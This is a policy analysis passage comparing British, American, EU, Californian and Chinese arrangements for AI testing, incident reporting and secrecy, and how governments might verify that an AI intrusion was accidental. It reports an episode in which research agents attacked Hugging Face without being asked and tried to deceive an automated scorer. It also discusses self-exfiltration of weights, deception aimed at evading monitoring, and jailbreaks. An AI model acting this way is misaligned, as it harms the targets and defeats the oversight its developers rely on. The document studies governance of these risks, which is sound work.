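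A government could send a first message without settling this. It could report that an intrusion seems to come from a laboratory on its territory, that the government did not order the intrusion, and that the laboratory has shut down the agents. It could also list the server names and accounts involved, so that the other side could recognise the rest of the traffic. European nuclear regulators similarly advise their plants to respond first and classify later.

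Whether the other side believes the message depends partly on when it arrives. Suppose a victim state initially thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely, and consider some invented percentages. If the other government would report an intrusion that nobody had noticed in 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, its message raises the probability of an accident to:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

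Once the victim has discovered the intrusion, a government that attacked deliberately has much more reason to call it an accident. If it would do so in 60% of attacks, and an innocent government would do so in 90% of accidents, the claim raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. OpenAI messaged Hugging Face after Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion, whereas the organisations that Anthropic notified in July had noticed nothing.

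Governments can give early notice only if their companies inform them first. In the Project Syndicate commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin argue that leading AI companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information that a safety channel between the two countries would need. No US federal law specifically requires them to. In China, many of the most experienced specialists work at research institutes that have no authority to inspect a company's internal logs.

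A suspicious government would then ask for proof. The most persuasive evidence would be the instructions, the agents' reasoning and the network logs, but these would also reveal the existence and capabilities of an unreleased model and weaknesses in the developer's defences. METR's investigation indicates how much a company might withhold even from investigators it invited. OpenAI let METR read unredacted transcripts but allowed it to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. A rival government would probably see less than METR did and have less trust in what it saw.

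It would also have to consider forgery, since an intelligence service could stage an attack as a test and write innocent instructions for it. Developers could partly address this by depositing a fingerprint of each day's test logs with a neutral body. After an incident, they could open the logs for the relevant days and show that nobody had rewritten them since. This would not expose logs that were already false when fingerprinted, including any that the agents themselves had altered.

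An investigator could also run the same model on the same task to see whether it attacks again. METR could not do this with the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out one of the best checks on the explanation. A government that expected to have to prove that an attack was accidental would want to keep a copy of the model that an outside investigator could run in strict isolation.

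Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. After an incident, this could mean having a neutral team read the records on the developer's premises and report only whether anyone had ordered the attack. The team would use the safety assessor's evidence to settle a security dispute, but neither government would have to hand that evidence to the other. Speed would be a serious problem, because in a crisis between two governments the victim might have only hours to decide how to respond. METR's report appeared 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, even though METR had the developer's cooperation.

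## Evidence from governments that joined or divided the work

The United States and China have not said who would staff their incident channel, but several governments have already decided which of their own officials receive AI test results and incident reports. Britain, the European Union and California mostly handle safety and security together. A civilian centre in the United States did much the same until an executive order in June 2026 gave national security agencies the main decisions about models' hacking abilities.

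### A new name in Britain

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work "won't change".

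Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name "better reflects" what the team had always done (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). This was nearly true, as the one clear change was a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child abuse.

The institute's work still covered accidents after its name changed to include "security". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Two months after the renaming, the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. That summer it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. It has since tested whether models, including GPT-6 Astra, carry out attacks that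 nobody requested.

The published work therefore supports Kyle's statement. A change of emphasis could still have affected staffing or kept some projects from starting, and outsiders would not be able to see either effect.

AISI studies both misuse and loss of control. It draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on cybersecurity, and on the defence ministry's scientists. But it does not do everything that security verification would require, such as checking whether a foreign government is keeping an agreement. It also has no regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so it tests American companies' models with their permission.

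The institute has moved closer to the intelligence services but still publishes. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. AISI later published its cyber results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, along with an account of its own July incident. It chooses what to release, so these reports don't show how much it withholds. But they do show that an institute with a security mandate and ties to intelligence can publish safety findings.

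### The American centre loses the decision

The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which a Commerce Department press release described as "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still supposed to be industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

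The centre was already working with secrets before the executive order. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that testing would take place in classified settings, on models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some work with secrets is unavoidable, because testing whether a model gives away nuclear weapons secrets requires comparing its answers with them.

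President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
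3. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order makes participation voluntary and rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had completed the framework by its August deadline.

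NIST has only a consultative role in this process, and it is not on the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult on the threshold. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the NSA, through its AI Security Center, and several other national security officials to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA therefore helps prevent theft and also decides which models are dangerous enough to meet the threshold.

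Under the division of findings that seemed workable for model evaluations, the safety body would run the capability tests and send the security body a short verdict. The American order roughly reverses this, since the security agency controls the decisive test and shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order is also narrow, covering cyber capability but not mentioning biological weapons or what models do unprompted. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to protection against external threats. A safety assessor would still need to know whether a model launches attacks unprompted, and the order does not assign anyone to find out.

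The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would add time and cost but provide a second opinion without publishing anything secret.

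Comparing the NSA with nuclear inspectors strengthens the objection. The IAEA keeps a state's inventories confidential but publishes its figure of 8 kg for plutonium. The American government has published neither the results for covered models nor the threshold. A developer can ask which side of the threshold its model is on, but an outside researcher can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

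### What the government restricted in June 2026

The government imposed two separate restrictions that month, one on CAISI's reports and one on access to models.

On 9 June, it became public that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The sources are unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had also made CAISI remove its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies, so the government still had the findings.

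Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five senators describe what followed in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. It had cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was, and officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak.

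In this case the government treated a jailbreak as grounds for export controls, though an inspector concerned only with theft could ignore one. Foreign customers were using the model on Anthropic's servers, so blocking their access to its most dangerous capabilities depended on the filters. A government that controls who can use models, as well as who holds their weights, will want the safety assessor's filter results too.

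The senators accept that the concern may have been real, but object that nobody outside the process could tell how serious it was. They ask how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and which agencies evaluate the risk and which make the decision. That last question is fair, since CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension without much effect on the outcome, according to Transformer.

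### The reports that still came out

CAISI still published some assessments. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model.

The GLM-5.2 report shows what the public can learn from such work. CAISI found that the model refused most hacking requests that were obviously malicious, but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack on a software flaw without an openly malicious framing. This finding is useful to safety assessors, but it could also help criminals word their requests. Publication probably did little harm in this case, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals.

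This suggests a reasonable policy that might explain the pattern. A government could publish findings about open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal, and keep quiet about closed ones. However, the GLM-5.2 report does not follow this policy consistently. For comparison, CAISI printed the scores of three closed American models on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, with the developers' system-level filters disabled:

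| Model | Developer's country | Score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | United States | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | United States | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 21.4% |

A foreign intelligence service could use this list to choose which model to steal. The written results for Kimi K3 reveal less, giving only averages for "the most cyber-capable" American models. Those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

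Both reports make American companies look good by showing that Chinese models are behind, which is another possible reason officials allowed their publication. Two reports are too few to tell whether officials decide what to publish based on security or public relations.

### Why the halt happened and why it lasted

By November the silence had lasted longer than the official reason could easily explain. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The August deadline for the framework had passed three months earlier.

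AP's statement needs a small qualification, because the centre helped write the October guidance on control incidents, which NIST published. The centre could still give general advice, but the public no longer received its findings about particular models.

Secrecy for security reasons is the best-supported explanation for the June halt. The instruction came from the national cyber director's side of the government within days of an order that made cyber benchmarking classified, and it was tied to carrying out that order. The administration has since also refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents on the testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

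A dispute over who controls evaluation may have contributed. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over it, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Stopping a rival's publications is an effective way to reduce its influence, and secrecy is a respectable reason to give for doing so. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a concern for secrecy from a wish to weaken a rival, because both would have led to the same instruction.

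The loss of leadership explains much less of the June decision. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, so Fall was still in charge when the halt began. His departure may help explain why publication did not recover, since an acting director who also runs NIST has little time and perhaps little wish to challenge the White House.

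Limited funding is a weak explanation for a sudden stop in publishing. AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI, the British institute, has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A centre this small would be expected to publish less than AISI, but its funding was also limited on 1 May, when it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

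Some critics quoted by AP worry that the White House could mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. But OpenAI had lobbied for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, but that objection to testing doesn't require the results to be secret.

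There is good evidence that security officials stopped the reports in June, but weaker evidence on why the centre was still not publishing them in November. By then, secrecy, the vacant directorship and the White House's closer control were all possible causes. If a permanent director took over and the reports did not resume, secrecy or political control would become a more likely cause than the vacancy.

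The public's loss is also easy to exaggerate. Most of the recent reports that members of Congress cited concerned Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, made the best case for publication. He asked the White House to let CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help later researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not object to a role for the NSA. Khanna's complaint was partly about the disappearance of findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Those findings belong to neither security verification nor safety assessment as defined here.

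AISI has meanwhile published results for American models, which partly makes up for how little the US government has disclosed. Transformer notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have been unable to disclose what it found, and secrecy makes it hard to tell which.

### One regulator in the European Union

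The EU's AI Act gives oversight of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 55 sets four duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

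The Act uses a compute record to help decide which models these duties cover. It presumes that a model has capabilities high enough for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. An inspector could check the compute figure, and a judgement about capability can correct the classification based on it. This avoids some of the crude results of a compute limit, but only because a single body can look at both kinds of evidence.

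The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply, covers both accidents and theft in a single chapter, "Safety and Security". Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter also requires measures against insiders who might steal the weights, and it treats a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as one such threat.

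The deadlines for incident reports follow the same approach. A signatory has five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code lists "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights as an example. The bracketed "self" means that the developer must report a leak even if the model itself was responsible. The deadline is ten days for deaths and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

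Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires confidentiality for everything that developers supply under Article 55. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, inspections, criminal proceedings, and public and national security interests. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary and must secure what they receive. The rules don't prevent them from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings, and they may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. On paper, a European official who learned of a dangerous flaw would have more freedom to warn a neighbouring country than a nuclear inspector who noticed a safety hazard such as a corroded tank.

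The full reports go to the AI Office, but the public sees much less. The code asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove anything that would weaken their protections or expose commercial secrets.

This arrangement joins two functions but leaves out a third, national security. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. The AI Office could learn that a company's weights had leaked, but it has no mandate to find out whether a member state's intelligence service was building a forbidden model. The Office also both promotes and regulates AI in Europe, a combination that the Convention on Nuclear Safety tries to prevent for nuclear power.

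The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these models only since August 2026, so the rules are still better evidence of how legislators think security verification and safety assessment fit together than of how well combining them works.

### California's list of incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that puts theft and loss of control in the same category. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The category has four parts:

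- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

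A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

The law avoids arguments about jurisdiction, since one office receives the report whatever the cause. But the first and third parts of its definition apply only if somebody is hurt. A spy who copied the weights without hurting anyone would not trigger a report under the first part, although this is the event a security verifier would most want to know about. The European code would require a report within five days. The difference comes from a few words in the definition and has little to do with whether one body or two receive the report.

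The third part would not apply to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was injured. The fourth part would be harder to apply. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, but lawyers could argue about whether the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

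California keeps most of the evidence from the public. The state's public records law does not cover incident reports from developers, reports from employees, or the summaries that large developers must send about risks from models they use internally. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary that combines the cases and leaves out the companies' names.

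Developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact these for security or commercial reasons, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe the kind of information they removed and why. The American testing centre could copy this modest rule. A reader who knows that a section on network attacks is missing can at least ask an authorised official to check it.

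### China spreads the duties

China has no single counterpart to AISI or the AI Office. Seven agencies issued its 2023 rules on generative AI, led by the Cyberspace Administration, which registers services offered to the public and enforces rules on content. The industry ministry handles industrial policy, the police handle computer crime, and the Ministry of State Security handles espionage. A national standards committee has published a governance framework that covers loss of control, while research institutes do much of the technical work. Having several agencies does not separate safety from security, because a company's model can fall under several of them at once. A foreign government with an urgent question may also not know which agency can answer it.

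### Comparing the four main cases

| Government | Mandate | Evidence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One institute studies misuse and loss of control, with help from security agencies | Tests of models that companies supply voluntarily or anyone can download | AISI publishes many results and decides what to withhold |
| United States | The NSA decides which models are covered for cyber capability, while CAISSI tests models more broadly | Classified benchmarks and voluntary access before release | Officials halted CAISI's model assessments in June 2026, but two on Chinese models appeared in July |
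| European Union | The AI Office oversees safety and cybersecurity, and national security is excluded | Compulsory evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures | Confidential to authorities, with warnings permitted and summaries from developers |
| California | An emergency office receives reports of theft, loss of control and deception | Compulsory incident reports, some only after injury, and risk summaries | Reports exempt from public records law, with anonymous annual summaries from 2027 |

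None of the four separates security verification from safety assessment the way nuclear governance separates safeguards from safety. EU and California legislators seem to have found it easier to send both security and safety incidents to one office. That is some evidence that having one office receive both is practical, but it doesn't show that the office would investigate both well. Neither government has yet published enough about its cases for anyone to check.

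The contrast between Britain and the United States is more informative but still weak evidence. Both governments tested some of the same companies' models and dropped "safety" from the name of their testing body, but only one halted its model assessments. The two countries also differ in money, leadership, the president's quarrel with Anthropic and the NSA's role, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most. The American case shows that security officials can stop the publication of safety findings, and the British case shows that this doesn't always happen. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it would happen elsewhere.

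All four governments were also dealing with companies that sell on their territory or want their cooperation. None of them was checking whether another state had kept a promise, which is a nuclear inspector's main job. The closest any of them came was testing Chinese models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which no inspector could do with a model that the Chinese government kept secret.
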